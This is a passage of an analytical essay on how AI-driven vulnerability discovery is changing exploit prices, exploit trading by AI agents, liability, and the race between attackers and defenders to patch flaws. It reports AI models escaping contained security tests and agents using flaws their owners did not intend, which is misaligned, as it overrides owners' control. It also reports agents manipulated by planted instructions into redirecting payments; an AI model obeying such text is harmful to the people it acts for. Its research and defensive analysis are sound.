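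That unchanged list is slight evidence against the claim that top prices are still climbing. If offers had kept growing at 44% a year, Crowdfense's $7 million offer for an iPhone chain would have passed $14 million within two years. Actual payments could also have fallen while the list stayed the same. According to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*, brokers have historically paid 30 to 70% of their advertised maximums, so a broker could cut its payment for a $7 million chain from $4.9 million to $2.1 million and still be within that range.

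Operation Zero cut its top price for phone chains to $2.5 million in August 2025. That same month, a new company was offering $20 million for tools that could hack any smartphone, according to the headline of a TechCrunch story that the compilation cites.

The most useful recent figure for common flaws is the $80,000 asking price for a Joomla exploit that Positive Technologies reported in May 2026. In 2019, Zerodium offered up to $100,000 for exploits against Joomla and similar website software. An asking price differs from a broker's offer, but there is no sign of a collapse in these two figures. It may have been too early to see one. In May, none of the models Xint tested could find the Chrome flaw that one of them found for about $4 in September.

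BI.ZONE's study of criminal forums, which runs to October 2026, contains a possible sign of oversupply. Antipov describes one advertisement for five flaws in a single WordPress add-on and another for seven flaws in add-ons that handle subscriptions and logins. Sellers may be bundling flaws because buyers no longer pay much for a single one. This is weak evidence, though, because criminals were selling exploits in packages long before AI could find any.

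The best guess for the next year or two is still that prices will split, with website exploits getting cheaper and zero-click phone chains staying expensive. AI has already made some flaws in website software almost free to find, but nobody has publicly shown an AI-built zero-click chain against a current phone. Browser chains fall between the two, and their prices seem the most likely to swing. A few invoices for the same product from before and after the summer of 2026 would be better evidence than all the public price lists.

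### What could push prices up

Software makers can use AI to redesign their products as well as to patch them. Ellis cites Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement, a defence against memory errors that Apple spent five years building into its chips and software and released in September 2025. Dowd, as paraphrased by Ellis, thinks companies can now finish redesigns much faster than the two years they used to take. Stronger defences make each attempt to develop an exploit slower and more likely to fail, which raises the make-or-buy limit. But a redesign can also break existing exploits, which shortens their lives and lowers the lifespan limit. Redesigns will therefore raise prices only where access is worth much more to buyers than they currently pay for it.

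Shorter lifespans also increase demand for replacements. In the $1 million example, a buyer who wants continuous access needs about one exploit every seven years if the average lifespan is 6.9 years, but about four a year if it is three months. With the shorter lifespan, the most the buyer would pay for each exploit falls by 94%, but the most they would spend per year rises from about $590,000 to $980,000. Total spending on exploits could therefore grow even as the price of each one fell. If many buyers lost their exploits at once and few sellers had spares, prices could rise too, at least for a while.

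Lower prices would also bring in new buyers. Ellis cites Atlantic Council research that counts more than 80 governments as buyers of spyware, and some local police forces already buy it. Agencies that can't afford a $5 million chain might compete for one at $500,000, which would slow the fall in price. They would also use exploits more often and perhaps less carefully, giving defenders more chances to detect the exploits. Some of the extra demand would therefore shorten the time exploits keep working, which is what buyers are paying for.

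### From exploits to access

If an exploit might stop working next month, a buyer will want the seller to share the risk. Payment by instalments already does this. Maor Shwartz, one of the former brokers Ellis cites, paid part of the price after testing the exploit, which took about two weeks, and the rest over three to six months.

When buyers pay in instalments and can stop once the flaw becomes public, sellers lose more if exploits have short lifespans. Half of Vitaliy Toropov's $45,000 from Hacking Team, for example, was due in later instalments. If Hacking Team could stop paying once the flaw became public, Toropov could expect to receive about $44,600 with an average lifespan of 6.9 years, but about $36,300 with an average of three months. Sellers might respond by asking for more money upfront or by selling to someone who pays at once.

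A subscription spreads the risk over many exploits, so losing one matters much less to a subscriber than to a customer who bought only one. Such subscriptions existed before AI vulnerability discovery. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* records that around 2011 to 2013, small American and European suppliers charged about $2.5 million a year for some 25 zero-days, or about $100,000 each. The National Security Agency bought a 12-month subscription from the French company Vupen in 2012 and has kept the price secret.

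A supplier could go further and guarantee to replace any exploit that stops working. The buyer in the example would pay up to $1 million a year for access that never lapsed. If exploits lasted three months on average, the supplier would need four replacements a year and would make money at that price as long as each cost less than $250,000. An experienced team with good AI tools might manage that easily. But the guarantee works like insurance, so the supplier would be in trouble if all its customers claimed at once. That could happen if it searched with the same models as everyone else, because its exploits and spares could then all stop working in the same week.

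This favours larger suppliers, who can keep spare exploits and search for new ones in several ways. d'Antoine thinks the lone hacker who perfects one valuable exploit probably no longer has a viable business, and she advises researchers to form lasting teams. She also wants government customers to work more closely with the industry instead of waiting for finished exploits from a small group of suppliers.

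Some customers buy a spyware service instead of exploits. Under a leaked 2016 price list, NSO Group charged $500,000 to install Pegasus and $650,000 to spy on ten iPhones or Android phones. A hundred more targets cost $800,000, or $8,000 each. NSO could replace the exploits behind the service without changing what the customer had paid for. The compilation finds that these prices per target have barely changed since, although brokers' top offers for an iPhone chain more than tripled between 2016 and 2024. If the price of an exploit chain now fell just as far, a spyware company might keep the savings rather than lower its prices.

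## Could AI agents buy and sell exploits on their own?

An exploit is hard to sell because the buyer can't judge it without seeing it, and seeing it may be enough to copy it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962 for information in general. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models it as a bargain between an inventor and an investor. The investor can use whatever the inventor reveals and not pay for it, so the inventor reveals nothing and there is no sale.

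Exploits get sold partly because buyers and sellers who expect to deal with each other again have a reason not to cheat. An AI agent can already look for a trading partner, negotiate and, if its owner allows it, pay. But it usually lacks a track record that would lead a stranger to trust it with a secret worth a million dollars.

### How people do it

Tsyrklevich (2015), in *Hacking Team*, reviews the Italian spyware company's leaked emails supplier by supplier. The seller usually took the first risk, because Hacking Team tested an exploit before paying for it. When it first bought from Vitaliy Toropov, it had three days to check that his Flash exploit worked on the advertised targets. It offered to fly him to Milan to watch, but he trusted the company to test it without him. Another supplier, Vulnerabilities Brokerage International, allowed two weeks for testing.

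In testing, Hacking Team found that an Adobe Reader exploit from Netragard didn't work on 64-bit Windows 8.1. Netragard pointed out that it had never promised it would, and the developer offered to add support for that version for another $30,000.

After the sale, the main risk was that a patch would make the exploit useless. Toropov wanted the full price up front and offered a free replacement if a patch arrived within two months, but Hacking Team kept to instalments. In April 2015 it bought his third exploit for $39,000. A patch made that exploit useless within a month, and Toropov supplied a free replacement, which used a flaw that stayed secret until the emails leaked. Both sides probably had more to gain from the next sale than from cheating. Many suppliers would sell only to governments, so Hacking Team couldn't easily replace him.

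These habits sometimes failed. Hacking Team appears to have bought a fake Microsoft Office exploit from a company called LEO Impact Security. It also lost a Firefox exploit to another buyer because it spent too long negotiating. Its $95,000 deal for a Windows exploit probably fell through too, since the emails tail off before testing began and the broker kept listing the exploit as available. The $95,000 figure is good evidence of the price both sides would accept, but not that Hacking Team paid it.

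Strangers can use escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the exploit passes a test. This stops the buyer from taking the exploit without paying, but somebody has to decide whether it worked. If the buyer decides, they can copy the exploit and ask for their money back, and if the third party runs the test, it gets a copy too.

A buyer's identity can be hard to verify, because secrecy is a good excuse for having no references. IRIS C2, which says it is based in McLean, Virginia, advertises $10,000 to $7 million for exploits, and its top price matches Crowdfense's for an iPhone chain. The business that operates its website is a registered federal contractor. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the people behind IRIS C2 are Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl, who both pleaded guilty to telecommunications fraud in 2022 and have a history of creating fake intelligence companies.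 Wohl said that Burkman had no part in daily operations, that the company had about 40 employees who couldn't list the job on LinkedIn, and that he couldn't discuss its government contracts. A contracting database shows no direct government contracts for the company.

The IRIS C2 case shows how easily a company can look respectable, but it isn't evidence that any researcher lost an exploit, because Krebs on Security doesn't document a purchase by the company. Brian Krebs heard about the company from someone at a conference, then looked up the address in its incorporation records and found Burkman there. An AI agent could run that search in minutes for every buyer it dealt with. But it could also stop at the company's contractor registration, which is real, and assume that the company has government customers.

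### Search

Finding a buyer is now largely a broker's job, and an agent could make it much cheaper. The agent could approach every known broker and contractor in an afternoon and handle deals too small to be worth a person's time. Wohl said many of the findings his company receives are unfinished. A buyer's agent could search among many researchers for the missing parts of an exploit chain.

Sellers reveal something about a flaw each time they offer it to a buyer. Tsyrklevich noticed that some entries in Vulnerabilities Brokerage International's catalogue were specific enough for a skilled reader to look for the flaw. This is a bigger danger now that a model can rebuild some exploits from a vague description. If an agent describes a flaw to a hundred possible buyers, a few of them may be able to find it without buying it.

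Agents are also bad at comparing offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. The customers' agents accepted the first proposal 60 to 100% of the time and usually ignored the third. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. If agents bought exploits this way, a seller would gain more from answering quickly than from offering a more reliable exploit.

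Some of the simulated businesses claimed awards they hadn't won, or put instructions to the customer's agent into their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, but such instructions often led GPT-4o to send all its payments to the dishonest business. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist better. However, exploit sellers are professionals at making software do things its owner doesn't want, so a buyer's agent would face much more skilful attacks than false claims about awards.

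### Proof

A machine can check much of what a buyer wants to know. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa et al., 2026) describes a system that accepts a suspected flaw only after running code that demonstrates what an attacker could do with it. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) runs each attack on several versions of the target, including the fully patched one. If the patched version still crashes, the flaw may be new. This method found two zero-days in Chrome's V8 component, and Google's bounty programme awarded $20,000 for one of them. A buyer's agent could use the same method to reject an old exploit sold as a zero-day, but the test wouldn't show how many other people knew about the flaw.

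Even with automated testing, a buyer who controls the test machine can copy the exploit, and a seller who controls it can fake the result. Cryptographers and economists have proposed two ways to avoid this.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement can be that someone ran a certain program on a certain input and got a certain output (*Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing*, 2026). In a proof that an exploit works, the program is the target, the input stays secret, and the output is evidence that something went wrong. In *Cheesecloth* (2023), Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues produced such proofs for three real flaws that were already public, including Heartbleed.

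| Program | Steps the program runs | Time for the proof | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT, an image converter | 5,000 | 3 min 40 s | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg | 79,000 | 1 h 22 min | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL (Heartbleed) | 1.3 million | 36 h 45 min | 460 GB |

Proving what happened in 1.3 million steps took nearly 37 hours, while an ordinary computer runs that many in roughly a thousandth of a second. Newer methods are probably faster. But Cuéllar and colleagues also worked from the programs' source code and partly adapted it by hand, which an outsider couldn't do for most of the software on an iPhone. They proved only that a memory error or a leak occurs, and a buyer would also want to know whether the exploit is reliable and stealthy.

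Smart contracts are a better fit, because a blockchain's rules are public and every computer on it follows them exactly. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes a proof that reveals the state of the blockchain before and after an attack but hides the transactions in between. The proof can show, for example, that a contract has lost its money. A valid proof means the same attack would work on the real blockchain.

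A zero-knowledge proof is only as reliable as the software that checks it. In early 2026 Google published such a proof to show that it had an unusually efficient design for a code-breaking quantum computation. Two weeks later, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presented a proof of an even more efficient design that didn't exist. The security firm had forged the proof by exploiting flaws in Google's code, and Google's unpatched checker accepted it. Google has since fixed the code, and its scientific claim still stands. Trail of Bits concludes that such proofs move trust from human experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. This is a problem in the exploit market, where a dishonest seller may well know how to break the checker.

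Stephenson and colleagues make a different objection, that buyers learn only what they think to ask about. In their example, a buyer who wants a forklift gets proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, and receives an elephant. Similarly, a proof that an exploit takes control of a phone would not show whether it makes the phone crash one time in three. The proof can also reveal too much, because rivals who learn that a particular component has a flaw know where to search.

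**Letting agents look and forget.** Stephenson and colleagues prefer to let the buyer's agent see the whole secret but keep it from taking anything away unless there is a deal. Both sides' agents run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering the program inside. The seller's agent reveals the secret, the buyer's agent examines it, and they bargain. If both accept, the buyer gets the secret and the seller gets the money. If either refuses, the program deletes everything. The name NDAI plays on "NDA", a non-disclosure agreement, which people can break because they can't forget what they have read.

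In the model, the two agents split the gains from the deal equally. If the seller could get a fraction *a* of the secret's value without this buyer, the price is (1 + *a*)/2 of that value. Suppose an exploit is worth $1 million to an agency and the seller could get $400,000 for it elsewhere. The price would be $700,000, and each side would be $300,000 better off than without a deal. Moderate mistakes by the agents still leave both sides better off on average, because the buyer can cap what its agent may spend and the seller's agent can turn down offers that are too low.

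Sealed hardware does get broken, so Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among machines from several providers. Thieves would then need to break into *k* of them. If *p* is the chance of detecting each break-in and *C* is the penalty, their final formula for the most valuable secret the system can protect is:

Security limit = *k* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) / (1 − *p*)^*k* × *C*

With three machines, a 50% chance of detection and a $1 million penalty, the limit is $21 million, more than any broker has offered for an exploit. But the formula assumes the thieves are caught if anyone notices even one of the three break-ins. An earlier line of the derivation implies that someone must notice all three, which would lower the limit to about $430,000. The formula also assumes the providers are businesses that fear a penalty, but a government might order them to cooperate. Exploits also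 pose a problem that inventions don't, because testing an exploit means running an attack inside the environment that is supposed to contain it.

The agents would also have to recognise when they are safe. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models act as the agent of an inventor selling an invention. A separate model scored how much of the invention each reply revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything), over 2,000 runs.

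| What the seller's agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in a sealed environment | 0.30 |
| It is in one, with no evidence | 0.45 |
| It is in one, and a security check passes | 0.47 |
| It is in one, but the security check fails | 0.09 |

All ten models became cautious when the check failed. When it passed, they reacted very differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more than doubled its disclosure, while GPT-4o cut its own by about 71%. The second row is the most worrying for a seller, because an unsupported claim of safety, which a dishonest buyer could easily make, raised disclosure by almost half. The runs used a simulated security check and no real sealed hardware, so they measure how models respond to evidence, not whether the hardware works. An owner could avoid much of the problem by having ordinary software verify the environment before the agent receives the secret.

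### Price

AI agents can already handle the haggling part of a trade well. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. The agents wrote advertisements, made offers and closed deals without consulting the employees. They agreed on 186 sales worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to hand over the goods.

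Anthropic secretly ran other versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, a difference of roughly 13% on an average price of about $20. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when the stronger model was selling it and $38 when the weaker one was. People with the weaker model rated their deals just as fair as everyone else did. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference.

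Nobody knows whether an advantage of this size would carry over to exploits, but the losers would be even less likely to notice, because exploit prices are usually secret, whereas anyone can look up what a used bike costs. Inexperienced sellers already face brokers who know the market far better than they do. A good agent could help such a seller, though the broker could use a better one.

An agent also needs to know what its owner already has, or it may buy duplicates. One agent bought an Anthropic employee a snowboard identical to one he already owned. To prevent this, an intelligence agency would have to give its buying agent a list of the agency's secret exploits.

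### Payment

Letting an agent spend money is riskier than letting it bargain. Anthropic put a Claude model in charge of a small office shop, which lost money in the first phase. In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop ran on newer models with better tools and rarely had a losing week. Anthropic still didn't let the agent pay for anything until a human had checked the purchase.

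The shop's agent remained easy to fool. A member of staff convinced it, with no evidence, that colleagues had voted on a name for its new manager, and it then announced that an employee was the chief executive. The real manager was a second AI agent, which Anthropic had added partly to stop the first one giving money away. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic puts this down to the two agents sharing the same model and therefore the same blind spots. An exploit buyer who used one copy of a model to approve another's purchases would have the same weakness, with far more at stake than the shop had.

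Payment systems for agents are already appearing. Bansal and colleagues mention Google's Agent Payment Protocol, developed with more than 60 organisations including Mastercard and PayPal, which relies on digitally signed "mandates" that record what an agent's owner authorised. Such a record would suit a software maker that buys flaws to fix them, but a criminal or a spy agency would probably not want one to exist.

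Agents could improve payment by instalments by checking for patches every day and releasing each payment only while the exploit still works. But it can be hard to tell which flaw a patch has fixed. Two of Toropov's Flash flaws were so similar that Hacking Team feared one patch would remove both. Adobe fixed the first in April 2015 but missed the second, which stayed secret until Hacking Team's emails leaked.

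### Exclusivity and support

None of these methods can guarantee that an exploit has only one buyer. A test or a proof can show that the seller has an exploit, but not that nobody else has it. Sealed hardware can delete the buyer's copy after a failed deal, but the seller had a copy before the deal and can keep it. Sellers also have a strong incentive to resell in secret. Toropov charged about three times as much for an exclusive sale, so at that rate a seller could collect about $120,000 for an exclusive sale of a $40,000 exploit and another $40,000 for each secret resale.

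AI makes this kind of cheating easier to hide. As models lead more people to the same flaws, a seller can more believably claim that someone else found the flaw independently. A buyer could demand a deposit that the seller loses for breaking the promise, but would then have to prove that the seller broke it. Reputation is also a weaker deterrent if an agent caught cheating can come back under another name. A buyer would therefore want to know which person or company is behind the agent, which many sellers would prefer not to reveal.

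A seller might come close to guaranteeing exclusivity by having an agent find the flaw inside sealed hardware and send the result straight to the buyer, so that the seller never holds a copy. But the seller could run the same search again, and a model repeats many of its findings from one run to the next. The buyer therefore still couldn't be sure of having the only copy of the exploit.

Support is easier to automate. An agent could test an exploit against each new version of the target on the day it comes out, tell the customer if the exploit has stopped working, and start on a repair. It could also offer a replacement from stock, as Toropov did. A seller paid for continuing support risks losing that income if it breaks exclusivity, which probably protects the buyer better than a written promise does. However, the buyer then depends on a seller who knows which exploits the buyer uses.

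### Using a flaw instead of selling it

Every difficulty so far comes from passing a secret from one party to another. An attacker whose own agent finds and uses a flaw doesn't have to inspect an exploit before buying it, trust a seller or enforce a promise of exclusivity.

Using an exploit instead of selling it is most attractive when the flaw can be used to steal money directly. A thief whose model could take $35 million from smart contracts, as Anthropic's did in simulation, would have little reason to share the proceeds with a broker. A flaw in a phone has few uses other than spying, so someone whose agent finds one but who doesn't want to spy on anyone still needs a customer, and the customers with the most money are governments.

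Governments could also use agents to find exploits instead of buying them. XBOW spent six days on its Chrome chain, less time than Hacking Team spent on some negotiations. An agency with an experienced team may therefore gain more from agents that search for exploits than from agents that trade them. If so, agents would shrink the market for ordinary exploits instead of taking it over. Trade would continue for flaws that most models miss and for buyers without the staff to check an agent's findings.

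An agent might also use a flaw when its owner didn't intend it to. AI models have entered real outside systems during security tests that their makers meant to keep contained. An owner who gives an agent a goal, a budget and hacking tools can't assume it will buy an exploit only when told to.

### Who is liable for an agent's purchase?

Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two automated systems can form a contract even if no person has reviewed its terms. An agent isn't a legal person and has no money of its own, so the person or company that deployed it is the natural party to hold to the deal. Anthropic's claim in *Project Deal* that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet" is therefore too strong for ordinary contracts.

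Criminal liability is harder to assign, because it usually depends on what a person knew or intended. If someone tells an agent to buy an exploit for a burglary, their intent is clear. It is less clear who is liable when an owner asks for something lawful and the agent does something unlawful. In the office-shop experiment, an employee proposed fixing a price now for onions to be delivered in January. Both AI agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that the Onion Futures Act, a US law of 1958, bans such contracts. Neither the agents nor, presumably, most of Anthropic's staff had intended to break the law.

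Suppose a security company tells its agent to buy whatever it needs to test a client's network, for up to $50,000, and the agent buys a stolen exploit from a thief. The company could say that it never chose the seller. A prosecutor could answer that the company gave an agent money to spend in a market full of thieves and didn't require anyone to approve the purchase. Sanctions add to the risk, because US law allows civil penalties even if the buyer didn't know the seller was on a sanctions list. The model's maker might share the blame if it had advertised the agent for this work, but it would argue that the customer set the task and the budget. A careful company would have a person approve the final payment, and a court could then question that person about the purchase.

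## Does cheap discovery favour attackers or defenders?

Cheap discovery helps both sides, because attackers can exploit the flaws their AI agents find and defenders can get them fixed. Which side gains more depends on who finds a flaw first and how long a fix takes to reach users. The evidence from 2026 suggests that defenders are good at finding flaws but bad at fixing them, especially when a volunteer has to write the patch or a slow-moving company has to install it.

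### What each side has going for it

A software maker has its own source code, while someone attacking a commercial product often has only the finished program. The maker also has the tests and tools needed to check a model's findings, and it can search new code for flaws before releasing it. One fix can protect every user, whereas an attacker has to break into each victim's system separately.

Software makers can also get the strongest models early. Anthropic's Project Glasswing partners got Mythos Preview in April 2026. The following month, Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, had more than five times as many patches as usual. Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. But this head start is short. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail the best models in hacking ability by four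 to seven months, down from six to ten (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*).

Attackers may need only one good flaw, while defenders would have to fix them all to be safe. Attackers can also study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, and many machines go unpatched for months. But an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that attackers usually have to take several steps after getting in, and each step gives defenders a chance to notice them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that hospitals, power companies and other critical services find it hard to adopt AI security tools without standard ways to check that the tools are reliable. Attackers can use unreliable tools because they can try again when one fails. Both editions leave open which side AI will favour.

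### A race for one flaw

A simple model, made up for illustration, shows why finding flaws faster may not be enough. Suppose that defenders find a particular flaw at a rate of *d* a year and attackers find it at a rate of *a* a year, independently of each other. After defenders find it, a fix takes *t* years to reach users. Defenders finish first if they find the flaw before attackers do and attackers still haven't found it when the fix arrives:

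Chance that defenders finish first = *d* / (*d* + *a*) × e^(−*at*)

The fraction is the chance that defenders find the flaw first. The second part is the chance that attackers don't find it while the fix is on its way.

| Scenario | *d* | *a* | *t* | Defenders finish first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 months | 66% |
| Only defenders search ten times faster | 15 | 0.5 | 3 months | 85% |
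| Both sides search ten times faster | 15 | 5 | 3 months | 21% |
| Both search faster, and fixes slow down | 15 | 5 | 6 months | 6% |
| Both search faster, and fixes speed up | 15 | 5 | 9 days | 66% |

When both sides search ten times faster, defenders still find the flaw first 75% of the time. But attackers now need only about ten weeks on average to find it, so a three-month wait for a fix is dangerous. More searching by defenders can't solve this, because even if they found every flaw instantly, they would fix it before attackers found it only 29% of the time.

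A head start helps defenders much more. If they get the faster search four to seven months before attackers do, they finish first 80 to 85% of the time, because most fixes arrive before attackers speed up. This is a strong argument for giving defenders early access to new models. The argument applies only to flaws already in the code, and only if fixes don't slow down as reports pile up.

The defenders' chance of winning the race for a single flaw can also be misleading. If a system has ten such flaws and any one of them would let an attacker in, defenders with a 66% chance on each flaw have less than a 2% chance of winning all ten races. If the attacker instead needs three particular flaws for an exploit chain, they get all three only about 4% of the time. If the defenders' chance falls to 21% per flaw, the attacker gets all three nearly half the time.

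The model assumes that an attacker who finds a flaw can exploit it and wants to, which is rarely true. It also assumes that every user patches at the same moment, and it leaves out what attackers learn from the patch. If the fix takes a month to write and two months to install, and attackers need a month on average to build an exploit from the patch, the starting figure of 66% drops to about 10% for a flaw that attackers want to exploit.

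*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) presents a more elaborate mathematical model, in which the number of active attackers can grow or shrink while a flaw remains open. It supports the idea that the relative speeds of attack, discovery and patching matter more than any one of them. But in its numerical example, AI makes patching fast enough that slow discovery becomes the bottleneck, and the number of exploits grows without limit. Which bottleneck matters in practice depends on the software.

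### What happened in 2026

Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. Monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, and attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly averages in the table come from Woollacott (2026), *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*.

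| Flaws exploited per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| The rest, by subtraction | 2.5 | 7 |

Zero-days rose by more than a third, while exploitation of already public flaws nearly tripled. The second figure is rough because of rounding, but the pattern fits Google's explanation that attackers may find it easier to use AI to study patches than to find new flaws. The flaws they exploit are also more dangerous. Markovic reports that they exploited 75 that Google rates high-risk in the first eight months of 2026, up from 28 in all of 2025.

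The rise in exploitation could partly reflect better detection. The rise in disclosures is also an imperfect measure of discovery, because it came partly from changes in how organisations report flaws, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). Still, disclosures doubled within eight months while zero-day exploitation grew much less. One would expect this if defenders were finding flaws before attackers more often, but attackers were exploiting some of those flaws before users installed the fix.

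### Two exploitation rates

Google found that attackers had exploited only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives a rate six times as high, 1.4% for the first half of the year, mainly because Google and VulnCheck count different flaws.

Google's rate includes only flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August. VulnCheck counted 495 flaws of any age for which evidence of exploitation first appeared between January and June, then divided by the number of flaws published in those months. Of these, 148 had been public for more than a year, and only 191 were exploited before publication or within a month of it. Counting only those 191 would lower VulnCheck's rate to about 0.5%.

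The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in sources. VulnCheck collects evidence from dozens of organisations, including several that watch for attacks on WordPress add-ons, and a third of the exploited flaws it recorded were in systems for running websites. Neither rate measures the chance that attackers will ever exploit a given flaw, because many of the flaws published in 2026 have been public for only a few months.

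VulnCheck is more optimistic than Google. Its count of newly exploited flaws rose 10% from the previous half-year, while the number of published flaws rose 45%. About 200 flaws were exploited within a month of publication, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025. VulnCheck concludes that giving defenders access to better models currently helps them more than it helps attackers. But its data end in June, before some of the best models for building exploits came out.

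The two agree that attackers are relying less on secret flaws and exploiting public ones sooner. The share of VulnCheck's exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 29% in 2025 to 23%, while the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80.

### Exploits built from patches

Attackers can still harm users when a defender finds a flaw first. An AI agent from the security firm Hacktron discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and the public learned of it in February 2026. Greig (2026, *Google*) reports that one group was exploiting it within four days of disclosure and five more within seven. They stole data and installed cryptocurrency miners.

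Building an exploit from a patch used to take skill, which gave users some time to install it. In *"No Public PoC" Is Dead* (2026), Anyday Security tested how much of that time is left by giving GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, the public advisory and patch for each of several hundred flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and the Linux kernel. For more than 200, the model produced at least a reproducible crash. The median cost was $25.42. Buyers on criminal forums used to offer about $2,000 for an exploit of a known flaw.

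Anyday published the test to promote its own service, and the headline number is less impressive than it sounds because turning a crash into control of a machine often takes much more work. The company doesn't say how many of the 200 went beyond a crash or how many attempts failed. It does describe one Linux exploit that cost $48.65 and gives an ordinary user full control. Even at a hundred times the median cost, a reliable exploit would be cheap for a criminal group planning to attack thousands of companies.

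Companies patch much more slowly than this. Moody's, the credit-rating firm, found a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and 107 days for other flaws. These figures are close to the three months in the race model, although *t* in that model also includes the time needed to write the fix. The data are from February 2026, so patching may have become faster since. Verizon's figures, summarised in Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In*, show a shorter median of 43 days across more than 13,000 organisations. But those organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the known exploited flaws, and the median presumably excludes those still open.

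Attackers' speed is harder to measure. Rapid7 found that 71% of vulnerability exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with VulnCheck's median of 80 days unless the two firms track very different flaws. Rapid7 also saw AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked (Townsend, 2026). Attackers often hide their tools, so the true share may well be higher, but AI can't account for all of the speed.

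The US cybersecurity agency CISA now tells federal agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days. If a fix reached every user that quickly, defenders in the race model would finish first 72% of the time, even with both sides searching ten times faster.

### Anthropic's backlog

Someone has to write a patch before anyone can install it. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's public ledger listed 5,276 distinct flaws found by its models. It marked 217 as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Only 15 flaws had been marked fixed in the previous two months, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026).

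The ledger makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. On the same date, Anthropic (2026) counted 629 flaws as patched. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that this count includes every reported flaw that maintainers have since released a fix for, while VulnCheck counted only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. The figures also leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products.

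By Anthropic's count, 12% of the reported flaws have a patch. In May the share was 6% (97 of 1,596), according to figures quoted by Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists. Maintainers are fixing a larger share, but the number of reported flaws without a patch has tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

Most findings haven't got that far. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate reports, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. At an hour each, checking the other 31,590 would keep 16 people busy for a year. Meanwhile, other people can find the same flaws. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) identified 18 cases in which maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. An attacker could also have found those flaws during the wait.

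Anthropic labels a finding in its ledger as a duplicate when it turns out to be the same bug as another of its own findings. The number of duplicates rose from two in September to 1,654 in November, which means Anthropic had reported the same bug twice to some maintainers. VulnCheck presents the rise as a result of other people finding the flaws first, but it is weak evidence of how often outsiders rediscover the flaws Anthropic finds.

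### The people who write the fixes

Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and AI has increased the number of reports they receive without giving them more time. A model can write a plausible but false report in seconds, while an expert may need hours or days to review it, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026).

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. That is far worse than the 94.2% of findings that Anthropic lists as genuine, but Anthropic's figure covers only findings that security firms had reviewed, and it includes real bugs that maintainers don't plan to fix. Anthropic has also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them. Claude's severity ratings also waste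 effort, because it rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings.

In late October curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws, so finders now have to post them publicly. This saves Stenberg work, but attackers can read each report as soon as the people who have to fix the flaw.

Better checking helps get findings fixed. KIberblick runs its own small AI search, in which someone checks each finding and includes a way to reproduce it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 findings it has reported to 15 projects. But each project received only eight findings on average, so these maintainers never had to handle a large number of reports at once.

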